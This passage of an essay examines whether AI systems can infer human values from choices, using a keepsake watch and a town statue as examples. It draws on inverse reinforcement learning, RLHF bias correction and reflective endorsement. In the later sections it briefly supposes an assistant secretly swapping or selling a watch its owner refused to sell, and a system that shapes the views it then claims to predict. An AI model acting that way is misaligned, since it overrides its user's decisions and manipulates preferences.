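To infer rewards from actions, the program needs an assumption about how well the woman acts. The usual assumption is that she is noisily rational, meaning that the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a noise scale. Suppose the original is worth $400 more to her than the duplicate, and her noise scale is $20. She would then refuse the duplicate plus $300 more than 99% of the time, and the duplicate plus $390 about 62% of the time. The program can infer the $400 from how often she refuses.

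But assuming that she is noisily rational settles the question in advance. Such a person makes only random mistakes, so the program will treat any consistent preference for originals as something she wants. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers model people's choice of routes and activities, warns that when a model leaves out something that affects choices, the learned reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints. If part of the woman's price comes from a half-belief that something of her father is in the watch, the program will count that part as something she wants too.

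### One refusal and many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a program could learn without that assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is a planner. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what she would do in every possible situation. All her good sense and all her biases are in p. A pair fits her when p(R) = π, where π is the policy she actually follows.

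They also make the program's task easier by letting it know π perfectly. It can already predict everything she will do, and only has to split π into a planner and a reward. They prove that it can't identify the right split without further assumptions. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because the planner can ignore the reward and always return the policy. So her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

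Her choices about the watch also fit planners more sensible than one that ignores what she wants. In pair A, her planner is sound and the original is worth $400 more to her than the duplicate. In pair B, the two watches are worth the same to her, but her planner overrates originals by $400. Both pairs predict that she will refuse $200 and $300, accept $450, and make the same slips near $400. Many other pairs make the same predictions.

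| Pair | What the original adds for her | What her planner adds by mistake | Her price | Effect on her of a swap for the duplicate plus $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | $0 | $400 | Loses $200 |
| B | $0 | $400 | $400 | Gains $200 |
| Mixed | $300 | $100 | $400 | Loses $100 |
| Better off without it | −$100 | $500 | $400 | Gains $300 |

More observation doesn't help the program decide between A and B. If it starts out thinking they are equally likely, it will still think so after ten thousand choices, because each choice was equally probable under both. Her lower price at the jeweller's counter doesn't help either, since her planner could be undervaluing the original there or overvaluing it on her wrist.

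Pairs A and B predict the woman's behaviour equally well but give opposite advice to anyone acting for her. In science, ties like this usually don't matter. In the blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, but scientists don't need to, because both are equally good for making predictions. A reader of the post gives a more troubling example about preferences. People who try heroin then behave as if they wanted it, so an AI could conclude that everyone wants heroin and that those who avoid it are making a mistake.

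### Why simplicity doesn't break the tie

Occam's razor justifies rejecting the angels, which complicate the theory for no gain, but it may not be enough to identify which pair, A or B, is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex a thing is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure A and B are about equally complex, since each has to record the $400 figure for originals somewhere.

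Some much stranger pairs are also very short. In one, the woman wants nothing, and her planner just carries out π. In another, her only goal is to do whatever π prescribes, and she pursues it perfectly. In a third, she wants to avoid doing what π prescribes, and her planner always picks the worst action available. Each takes only a line or two more to describe than π itself. Any pair that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to produce π, so no pair can be much shorter than these.

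Every sensible pair of reward and planner also has a reversed twin, which negates both. If the sensible pair describes a woman who loves her father's watch and competently keeps it, the twin describes a woman who would hate to have it and unfailingly pursues what she hates. The twin's description is only slightly longer.

Assuming that people never make mistakes gives absurd results, even though Occam's razor might still favour that assumption for its simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann mention anchoring experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate. A program that assumed these people were fully rational would infer that chocolate is really worth more to those with certain digits.

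The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a sensible pair must be much longer than the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture. They support it by arguing that a sensible pair has to specify how far the person goes wrong in every situation, that people disagree about such things, and that nobody has found a simple method for doing it. But a sensible pair could be very long and still be the shortest way to produce something as complicated as a person's behaviour. If the woman's brain contains wants and a faulty way of acting on them, the shortest description of π might include both, and the strange pairs would have to include that description. This objection is fair, but it leaves the reversed twin almost as short as the original and does not help separate A from B.

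Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the program needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody can deduce these assumptions from observations. They compare the problem with David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from facts alone. Because people often agree when they judge one another's mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share some normative assumptions, which a programmer could try to copy.

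Building in the assumptions people agree on should help a program classify anchoring, which almost everybody regards as a bias. It should help much less with the preference for originals, about which even Hood and Bloom disagree. A program given all of those assumptions might still be unable to choose between A and B.

### Learning the mistakes along with the wants

A less pessimistic response is to add a few mild assumptions and learn people's biases from the data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that doesn't allow for the student misjudging the time might infer that he enjoys losing sleep over deadlines.

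One group of researchers assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. That isn't enough to exclude the reversed twin, who has the opposite preferences and acts against them, so they added one of two further assumptions. Either the person is close to rational, or we already know what she wants in some tasks and can learn from those how she plans.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people moving around small grids with rewards in some squares. Some were short-sighted, some were overconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network learned how each kind planned while another step inferred what they wanted. The researchers then measured how much reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals. On average it collected 67% of the maximum when the program assumed people were perfectly rational, and 80% when it assumed noisy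 rationality. It collected about 90% when the program learned how people planned from tasks with known goals, and around 86% when the program started by assuming near-rational planning and adjusted from there.

Learning the biases helped, but less than it might have. For a perfectly rational person, an exact model of planning scored 98%, while the learned planners scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the networks lose more from imprecision than they gain from flexibility.

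When the researchers left out the near-rational starting point, the score fell to about zero, which means the inferred goals were useless. Yet when they moved the walls, one version without that starting point predicted the simulated people's actions better than any other method. For the perfectly rational person, it predicted 72% of actions, and no other method did better than 64%. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a program can predict people very well while being completely wrong about what they want.

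The two extra assumptions don't settle much about the watch. If the program assumes that the woman is close to rational, it will favour pair A, in which she makes no mistake. But it would favour the same kind of explanation for any other steady preference, including those nearly everybody calls biases, unless it had strong evidence to the contrary. If the program instead learns how she plans from tasks where her goal is obvious, such as buying petrol, it may find that she plans sensibly there and infer that she is sensible about watches too. Shah and colleagues admit, though, that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. To learn how she plans when a keepsake is involved, the program would need a keepsake whose value to her was already known.

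### Intervening instead of watching

An experimenter can also change the woman's situation and see what she does. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out when this can reveal a bias that observation alone can't. They imagine a user who repeatedly chooses between several slot machines without knowing how often each one pays out. The user learns sensibly from the results but may misperceive them. An observer sees only which machine the user picks.

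The simpler of the two biases that Biechy and colleagues study is static, meaning that a person misreads results at a fixed rate whatever she believes. Suppose a machine pays 40% of the time, and she notices every win but mistakes a quarter of her losses for wins. She will think it pays 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 55% of the time. She will then behave exactly like someone who reads the results correctly on a machine that pays 55% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who doesn't know the true rates cannot tell these two people apart, however long he watches. They also trained several classifiers on simulated histories, 10,000 of each kind, and the classifiers did no better than chance.

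An observer who could see the payouts would not have this problem. For the watch, the equivalent of the payout rate is how much the original is really worth to the woman, which is what the program is meant to determine.

The other bias is a form of confirmation bias, in which the more certain a user is that a machine is good, the more of her losses she reads as wins. The observer can test for this by making the machine lose every time. A clear-sighted user soon gives up on it, but the biased user explains the losses away and keeps playing. In simulations, 16 forced losses were enough to make the next choices of the two kinds of user overlap by no more than 10%. When the observer had to wait for users to choose the machine, reaching that level took 27 rounds.

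The same test can fail for a static bias. Biechy and colleagues show that the observer learns nothing from forced losses if a user sometimes overlooks a win but never imagines one, because a user who sees every result correctly but has worse machines would still behave identically. They leave open whether some intervention would work on a user who does imagine wins at a fixed rate, and whether watching without intervening could ever reveal the bias that depends on beliefs.

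They tested all this on simulated users, and they say 16 failures in a row would drive real people away. They also think experimenters should never fabricate results for real users.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result isn't contradicted by their positive result, which depends on allowing only a few kinds of people. Everyone in their model wants to win and learns in the same way, and people differ only in how they perceive the results. Armstrong and Mindermann's π already includes what a person would do in any situation an experimenter might arrange. If we allow any planner and any reward, a woman who stays at a losing machine might like the music it plays. An intervention can expose a bias only after we have ruled out such explanations.

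### Which kind of bias would essentialism be?

Confirmation bias sustains some beliefs about objects. A man might think that his late father's watch brings him luck at cards because he remembers the nights he won while wearing it and blames his losses on the other players. With his consent, an experimenter could have him play for a season without knowing whether he was wearing the original or a duplicate. If he won just as often with the duplicate, he would have the sort of evidence against his belief that he had been overlooking.

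The woman's half-belief implies nothing like that. If she thinks something of her father is in the watch, but doesn't expect it to make the watch run better or bring her luck, nothing that happens can count as a loss. That makes her more like pair B, in which the planner adds the same $400 every time. An experimenter could offer her other sums or keepsakes, but each new choice would fit both pairs equally well.

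A user who keeps playing a losing machine shows a bias, because the machine is bad and she wants to win. But when the woman keeps the watch after hearing every fact about it, her behaviour doesn't show whether she has a bias, because someone who values the watch for its history would do the same.

Essentialist beliefs may sometimes respond to evidence. Experimenters have shifted people's essentialist beliefs about groups, though learning about the looms barely changed the views of visitors to the Grayson Perry exhibition. Nobody seems to have tested whether evidence can change a belief that something of a dead relative remains in a keepsake. If it can, an intervention could show how much of the woman's price depends on that belief, but not whether the rest reflects bias or value.

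### What words, regret and brain scans add

Asking her what she wants gives the program one more piece of behaviour to interpret, and a planner can produce false statements as easily as bad purchases. The program still needs a rule that connects what people say to what they want.

One candidate assumption is that people's regrets are accurate. In the blog post *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong imagines somebody who has an even chance of being given a sword or an iPhone, and who says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone. Under this assumption, he prefers the sword. We still can't rule out that he is hopelessly irrational, since he might want the sword, intend to lie about it, and accidentally tell the truth. But if he also tries to get swords, and his actions keep matching his words, simplicity favours the rational explanation, because it is shorter than one in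 which two separate failures always agree.

If the woman sold the original watch for $200 and regretted it, the rule would favour pair A. Pair B could also explain her regret, since she might still be overrating the watch after the sale, and only the rule excludes that explanation. The rule has exceptions. A man may praise a present because a beloved aunt is in the room, and one reader of Armstrong's post points out that regret is uninformative in someone who regrets every choice. So it would help to know whether the woman would also regret keeping the watch when she saw what she could have bought with the money.

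Armstrong says that such a rule partly defines a person's true reward rather than discovering it. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), he goes further, claiming that a person's having certain preferences is an interpretation we choose, not a fact about the world. That may be right about the split between A and B, but it doesn't make all interpretations equally good. The woman has to live with the result, and she would have good reason to complain about a rule that treated whatever she pursued as what she wanted least.

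If someone puts a lower price on an original after hearing the psychology of contagion explained, the explanation may have corrected an error or talked her out of something she valued. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same ambiguity in advertising. When a manipulative advertisement gets someone to buy a product, the purchase could mean that she now wants it, or that the advertisement overrode her judgement without changing what she wants. A rule that treats changes caused by true information as corrections would settle many cases, probably including an accurate talk about contagion.

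Brain scans might seem to avoid the problem, since they show how a person reaches a decision as well as what she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a full house, and only an unlikely hand of four tens could beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. These different lines of reasoning both lead her to call. If we could see that she was calculating from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money.

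That works only if we know which activity in her brain is about the cards. Even then, if a scan showed that the brain of the woman with the watch responds to an offer to swap it the way other people's brains respond to an offer to wear a murderer's sweater, we would still have to decide whether her response was a false alarm or part of how she cares about her father.

People's choices, statements and regrets usually agree, so we can often avoid deciding which to trust. *Why we need a theory of human values* raises the worry that all three could conflict in extreme and unprecedented situations. The offer of a perfect duplicate is unprecedented. The woman might refuse the $300, say that she knows she is being silly, and then feel only relief when the friend sells the watch anyway. The program's record of her choices could not show which of these reactions it should trust.

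## What should an AI that learns human values do with such preferences?

The stranger's offer expires tonight, so the program has to act even though it can't tell from the woman's record whether her refusals come from a bias or a value. It could assume her choices reflect what she values and refuse for her, treat the premium she puts on the original as an error and sell, try to work out what she would endorse after thinking it over, or admit that it doesn't know and ask her. Each policy has defenders, and the companies that train chatbots already follow something like the first.

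### Taking choices at face value

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace this policy to the economists' idea that people's choices reveal what they want. They find it in recommender systems, which show users whatever they are most likely to click on, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 papers on giving AI human values and finds that most use preferences as a stand-in for values without defining values.

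In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Engineers use these choices to build a reward model, which gives every response a score, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. To get scores from choices, they usually assume that people are noisily rational, as programs that infer rewards from behaviour do. For a pair of responses, this noisy-choice or Boltzmann model implies that a person picks A over B with probability

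P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is a response's score and β, the "rationality parameter", is the inverse of the noise scale, so people with a higher β make fewer slips. Engineers typically use the same fixed β for everybody.

Suppose a user asks whether to swap his late father's watch for a perfect duplicate and $200. Response A advises keeping the watch and response B advises swapping it. If three out of four people prefer A and β is 1, the best-fitting score for A is about 1.1 higher than the score for B. The chatbot then learns to advise keeping the watch, even when the user, like the woman's brother, would be delighted with the $200.

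This policy is attractive because nobody has to decide which wants are respectable, and that matters when the watch belongs to an adult who can decide for herself. But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that comparisons between answers don't show why somebody preferred one or how strongly, and that training on them treats deep moral commitments and surface preferences alike.

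The woman's reason for her preference would matter if a jeweller had mixed up the two watches. A program that had learned that she wanted the watch her father wore would try to get it back. A program that had learned only that the watch in her drawer was worth an extra $400 to her would keep guarding the duplicate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so they want AI systems to learn concepts as well as scores. For the woman, one such concept might be "heirloom".

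### Correcting suspected biases

If some choices are biased, engineers could give those choices less weight. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by giving each choice its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

D is the estimated probability that bias influenced the choice, θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls as D passes the threshold. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets a β of 0.02. When β is close to 0, the noisy-choice model predicts something like a coin toss whatever the scores are, so the choice barely changes them.

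Horter and colleagues tested this on questions that psychologists use to reveal errors in reasoning. In the best-known one, people read about Linda, who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most then think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. The researchers simulated people's choices, with three biased answers for every correct one. A language model served as the judge and estimated D.

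On the larger of two sets of questions, a chatbot trained this way chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. After ordinary training, which uses a fixed β, the same model chose it only about 1.7% of the time, so it had copied the simulated biases almost completely. The method depends heavily on how reliably the judge identifies each bias. It beat ordinary training by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 biases the judge identified most reliably, and by a point or less on the four where the judge did little better than guessing.

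These are good results for questions with right answers. Nobody has a right answer to whether the woman should want her father's watch, so nobody could measure whether the same correction made a chatbot better or worse at advising her.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a bias. The smaller set of questions covers eight, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy, which is sticking with something because of what you have already spent on it. Horter and colleagues left stereotyping out of the larger set because they consider it a social rather than a cognitive bias. That is reasonable, but another team could have decided differently. A preference for originals isn't among the eight, but a judge could easily mistake it for the sunk cost fallacy, because both involve giving weight to the past. If the judge was trained on a lot of psychology, its training data will also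 include writers like Hood, who call the preference a bias.

Suppose the judge gives a D of 0.9 to every choice of "keep the watch" and 0.1 to every choice of "swap it". The three people who favoured keeping now count for almost nothing, and the best-fitting scores put swapping ahead by about 3.6. The chatbot would learn to tell everyone to swap, although three quarters of the people who trained it favoured keeping. None of them would have heard an argument for swapping, and the engineers might not notice the change.

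Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. By that standard, the preference for originals shouldn't be on the list of biases, since experiments have shown that people have it, not that it is irrational. But a judge that estimates D may not apply the researchers' standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the opposite problem, that any list will omit undiscovered biases. A program can't avoid needing a list by learning biases from behaviour alone, because behaviour doesn't separate biases from wants.

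Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, are much more willing to overrule people. They argue that evolution and culture shaped human values for survival in small groups, and that widely held values, such as tolerance of bribery, often damage the societies that hold them. They conclude that AI should aim for competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, even where most people would prefer something else.

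Yet under their own test, an AI should respect the preference for originals. They think AI should adapt to people's values where no external benchmark makes one side "straightforwardly correct" and where helping either side is compatible with those limits. No benchmark shows that either the woman or her brother is right about the watch, and an assistant can help both without lying or breaking the law. Kazeev and Phan also say that the user's goal determines how to measure success. Her goal is to have the watch he wore, so by their standard the $200 she would gain from the swap doesn't make her wrong to refuse it.

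Their limits do apply to what she believes. If she asks the assistant whether some trace of her father is in the original and not in the duplicate, it should tell her that there is no physical difference. It also mustn't give her the duplicate and call it the original to get her the $200. Kazeev and Phan rule out deceiving people, however much it would benefit them, and allow only the choices of emphasis and timing that an honest doctor makes. Telling her the truth seems the right way to correct a bias that rests on a false belief, because she learns what the correction is and can reject it. Changing β in training would make the correction without telling her.

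### Acting on what she would endorse

A program could also help the woman reflect and then act on her conclusion. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an ambitious version of this idea. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a more modest system, already built, that holds a conversation with each user and then judges new cases as that user would.

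In their first study, 21 people watched a simulated agent picking apples and collecting rubbish among its neighbours' orchards, and judged whether it was behaving respectfully. The system chose a few varied examples and asked each person to explain their verdicts. A language model then guessed which features the person was relying on, suggested others they might consider, and asked whether those mattered. Finally, the system asked about the case it was least certain how to judge.

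Afterwards, each person labelled 50 new cases. On a sample of these, the system was 68% accurate, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective conversation and 50% for guessing. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when it had to hit somebody, and the system scored 65% with the conversation and 53% without it. But small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's own labels did better in that study, at 79%, so the conversation was useful mainly because it needed only a handful of examples.

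In interviews, participants said their idea of respect had changed during the conversation, and Blair and colleagues report that the system's suggestions "actively shaped" it. They see this as a benefit of reflection, but it complicates their result because people labelled the test cases after the conversation. If a system persuaded people to adopt its idea of respect, it would then predict their labels well and appear to have understood them.

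In the watch example, such a system might usefully ask the woman how she would feel about a watch her father owned but never wore, or about the original with its dial and strap replaced. It might then suggest that she really wants a reminder of him, which the duplicate would provide equally well. She might agree because the suggestion is true, or because no one has clearly described her feelings to her before.

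Kanwal and Tran try to state formally what it would mean for a person to endorse how an AI system has treated her. They write τ for the whole history of her dealings with the system and θ_T for her preferences at the end of it. D_refl(τ; θ_T) is high if, looking back from those final preferences, she would have preferred some readily available alternative. The system may only act in ways that satisfy

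D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where ε is the amount of regret that the designers will tolerate. If the program sells the watch and she wishes a year later that it hadn't, it has probably broken the rule.

This rule has the same weakness as reflective endorsement in general, since a program could persuade her to stop caring about keepsakes and then sell the watch with her approval. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a limit on influence, which compares her preferences over time with what they would have been under some baseline, such as having no AI system. Suppose her premium would have stayed at $400, but conversations with the program lower it by $25 a month for four months. The monthly gaps of $25, $50, $75 and $100 add up to $250, so a budget of $200 would forbid this.

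The same budget would forbid it if her premium had fallen because the program truthfully told her that nothing physical of her father was in the watch. Kanwal and Tran also hold that a system shouldn't make her factual errors worse and may help to correct them, so a correction they permit can break their limit on influence. They leave the size of the budget and the choice of baseline open and say both involve value judgements. For the watch, I would exempt changes that come from accurate information and count all others.

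Designers could also check how far a program had shaped her conclusion. They might record what she says about the watch before any conversation, then have several people like her talk to assistants that make different suggestions. If those who hear "you want a reminder of him" end up willing to swap and those who hear "you want the one he wore" don't, the assistants largely shaped their conclusions. Agreement between the groups would be more reassuring, though assistants trained on the same text might all push people in the same direction.

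### What an answer is worth

The remaining policy is to stay uncertain and ask. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has defended a general version of it, in which machines don't assume they fully know what people want and let people correct them. Kanwal and Tran similarly say that a system unsure of someone's preferences should protect her future options, as keeping the watch does.

We can calculate when asking is worth the trouble. Suppose the program assigns a 0.7 probability to the woman's preference being a value. If it is, the original is worth $400 more to her than the duplicate, and if not, the two are worth the same. The swap brings her $200.

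- Swapping is worth 200 − 0.7 × 400 = −$80 on average.
- Keeping the watch is worth $0.
- Asking costs $20 in time and trouble. If the answer settles the matter, the program keeps the watch when the preference is a value and swaps when it isn't, which is worth 0.3 × 200 − 20 = +$40.

Asking whether she wants to swap wouldn't settle anything, because she would refuse either way. The program would have to tell her what the duplicate contains, and perhaps where her feeling might come from, and then ask.

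The 0.7 can't come from her choices, so somebody has to supply it. Someone who agreed with Hood might start at 0.3. Swapping would then be worth $80 on average, and asking would be worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = $120. With a $20 cost and a reliable answer, asking is the best policy for any probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so people who disagree about the value of originals can still agree that the AI should ask her.

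An unreliable answer changes this. If the probability that the answer is right is q, whichever way the truth lies, asking and then following the answer is worth

0.3 × q × 200 − 0.7 × (1 − q) × 200 − 20 = 200q − 160

dollars, taking the original figure of 0.7. An answer that is right 90% of the time makes asking worth $20, and at 80% asking is no better than simply keeping the watch. At 70% the question is useless. Even if the answer points to a bias, the chance that her preference is a value is still one half, and the program has spent $20 to learn nothing it can use. A program that influences her answer makes the answer less reliable in just this sense, so it may be better not to ask at all than to ask a leading question.

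Much also depends on whether the swap is final. Suppose instead that the stranger would reverse it within a month if he got back his $200 plus a $50 fee.

| Policy | Swap is final | Swap can be reversed for $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap without asking | −$80 | +$25 |
| Keep the watch | $0 | $0 |
| Ask, answer always right | +$40 | +$40 |
| Ask, answer right 80% of the time | $0 | +$21 |

If she can undo the swap, trying it is slightly better than asking an unreliable question, because the trial shows whether she misses the original. But this works only if somebody tells her about the swap and she knows within a month whether she does. If the program swapped the watches secretly, she would never ask for the original back, however much she valued it. An assistant that tried out sales its owner had already refused would also be making her decision for her.

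Refusing an offer is rarely as final as accepting one, so if the program can't reach her tonight, it can turn the stranger down and ask her next week. If there is an 80% chance that he or someone else will make a similar offer, waiting is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 200 − 20 = +$28, nearly as much as asking tonight.

All these figures assume that her premium is either entirely a value or entirely an error. If only $100 of it is an error, the swap still leaves her worse off, so even certainty that some bias is present would not justify selling.

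Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would question whether the program needs such a calculation. They propose that a general-purpose AI assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, not simply maximize the satisfaction of the user's preferences. A good human assistant doesn't sell a keepsake watch that his employer has refused to sell, even if he thinks she is being sentimental, though he gives his honest opinion if she asks. He can do this without deciding whether her attachment is a bias, and he can help her brother sell an identical watch. The calculation is still useful for deciding when to interrupt her with a question, but it doesn't justify selling her watch.

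*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude. Anthropic uses it in training but warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. OpenAI says that its Model Spec explains how its models balance users' autonomy against precautions to avoid harm or abuse. On that balance, the woman's wish to keep her watch ought to win easily, since it harms nobody. But a model instructed to respect autonomy must still judge whether she is exercising her autonomy or making a mistake, and much of that judgment would depend on how it had learned to see attachments like hers.

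### Replacing a town's statue

An assistant that serves one owner can ask her what she prefers, and she bears most of the harm if it gets the answer wrong. A program that advises a town on whether to sell a medieval statue and replace it with a perfect replica has no single owner to ask, and a mistake would affect many people.

Suppose the sale would bring each of 1,000 residents $10. Nine hundred don't mind which statue stands in the square, but the other hundred pray in front of the original and would each need $60 to make up for losing it. The total gain is $10,000 and the total loss $6,000, so a program that adds up preferences would recommend the sale, even if the hundred's preference were certain to be a value and not a bias. Taking the preference at face value protects an original that has a single owner, but it doesn't protect this one.

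Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to adding up preferences in this way. They would rather the people affected agreed on norms for the system to follow. The townspeople might agree that nobody may sell an object of worship without the consent of those who use it, or that the hundred should decide how to spend the money. Kazeev and Phan worry that people with corrupt or cruel values could agree on norms that reflect them, but the risk seems small in a dispute over a statue.

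Asking is cheaper per person in a town, because a survey of 200 residents can inform a decision that affects 1,000. But the wording of the question matters. A resident who would happily own a replica might still think the town shouldn't sell the original, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that simple comparisons don't let people separate their own preferences from their view of the public good. They studied what 1,500 people in 75 countries wanted from AI systems. About half asked for truthfulness, but they meant different things by it, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. Answers to a survey about originals would probably vary as much, since people answered so differently about sweaters and rebuilt boats.

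Selling the statue would also be final for the people who live in the town a century from now, and nobody can ask them. An AI should therefore need stronger grounds to recommend selling the statue than selling a watch. It should also insist that the town label the replica, since visitors who took it for the original would be misled in the same way as the woman whose watch the thief replaced.

One program may also advise thousands of towns. If a human adviser wrongly thinks that caring about originals is a mistake, a few statues are lost. If engineers train the same opinion into a widely used model, towns all over the world could get the same bad advice in the same year, and many of the originals would be in private hands before anyone noticed. A town worried about the weather can put the replica in the square and keep the original indoors. It gives up the buyer's money, but later residents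 can still decide what to do with the original.
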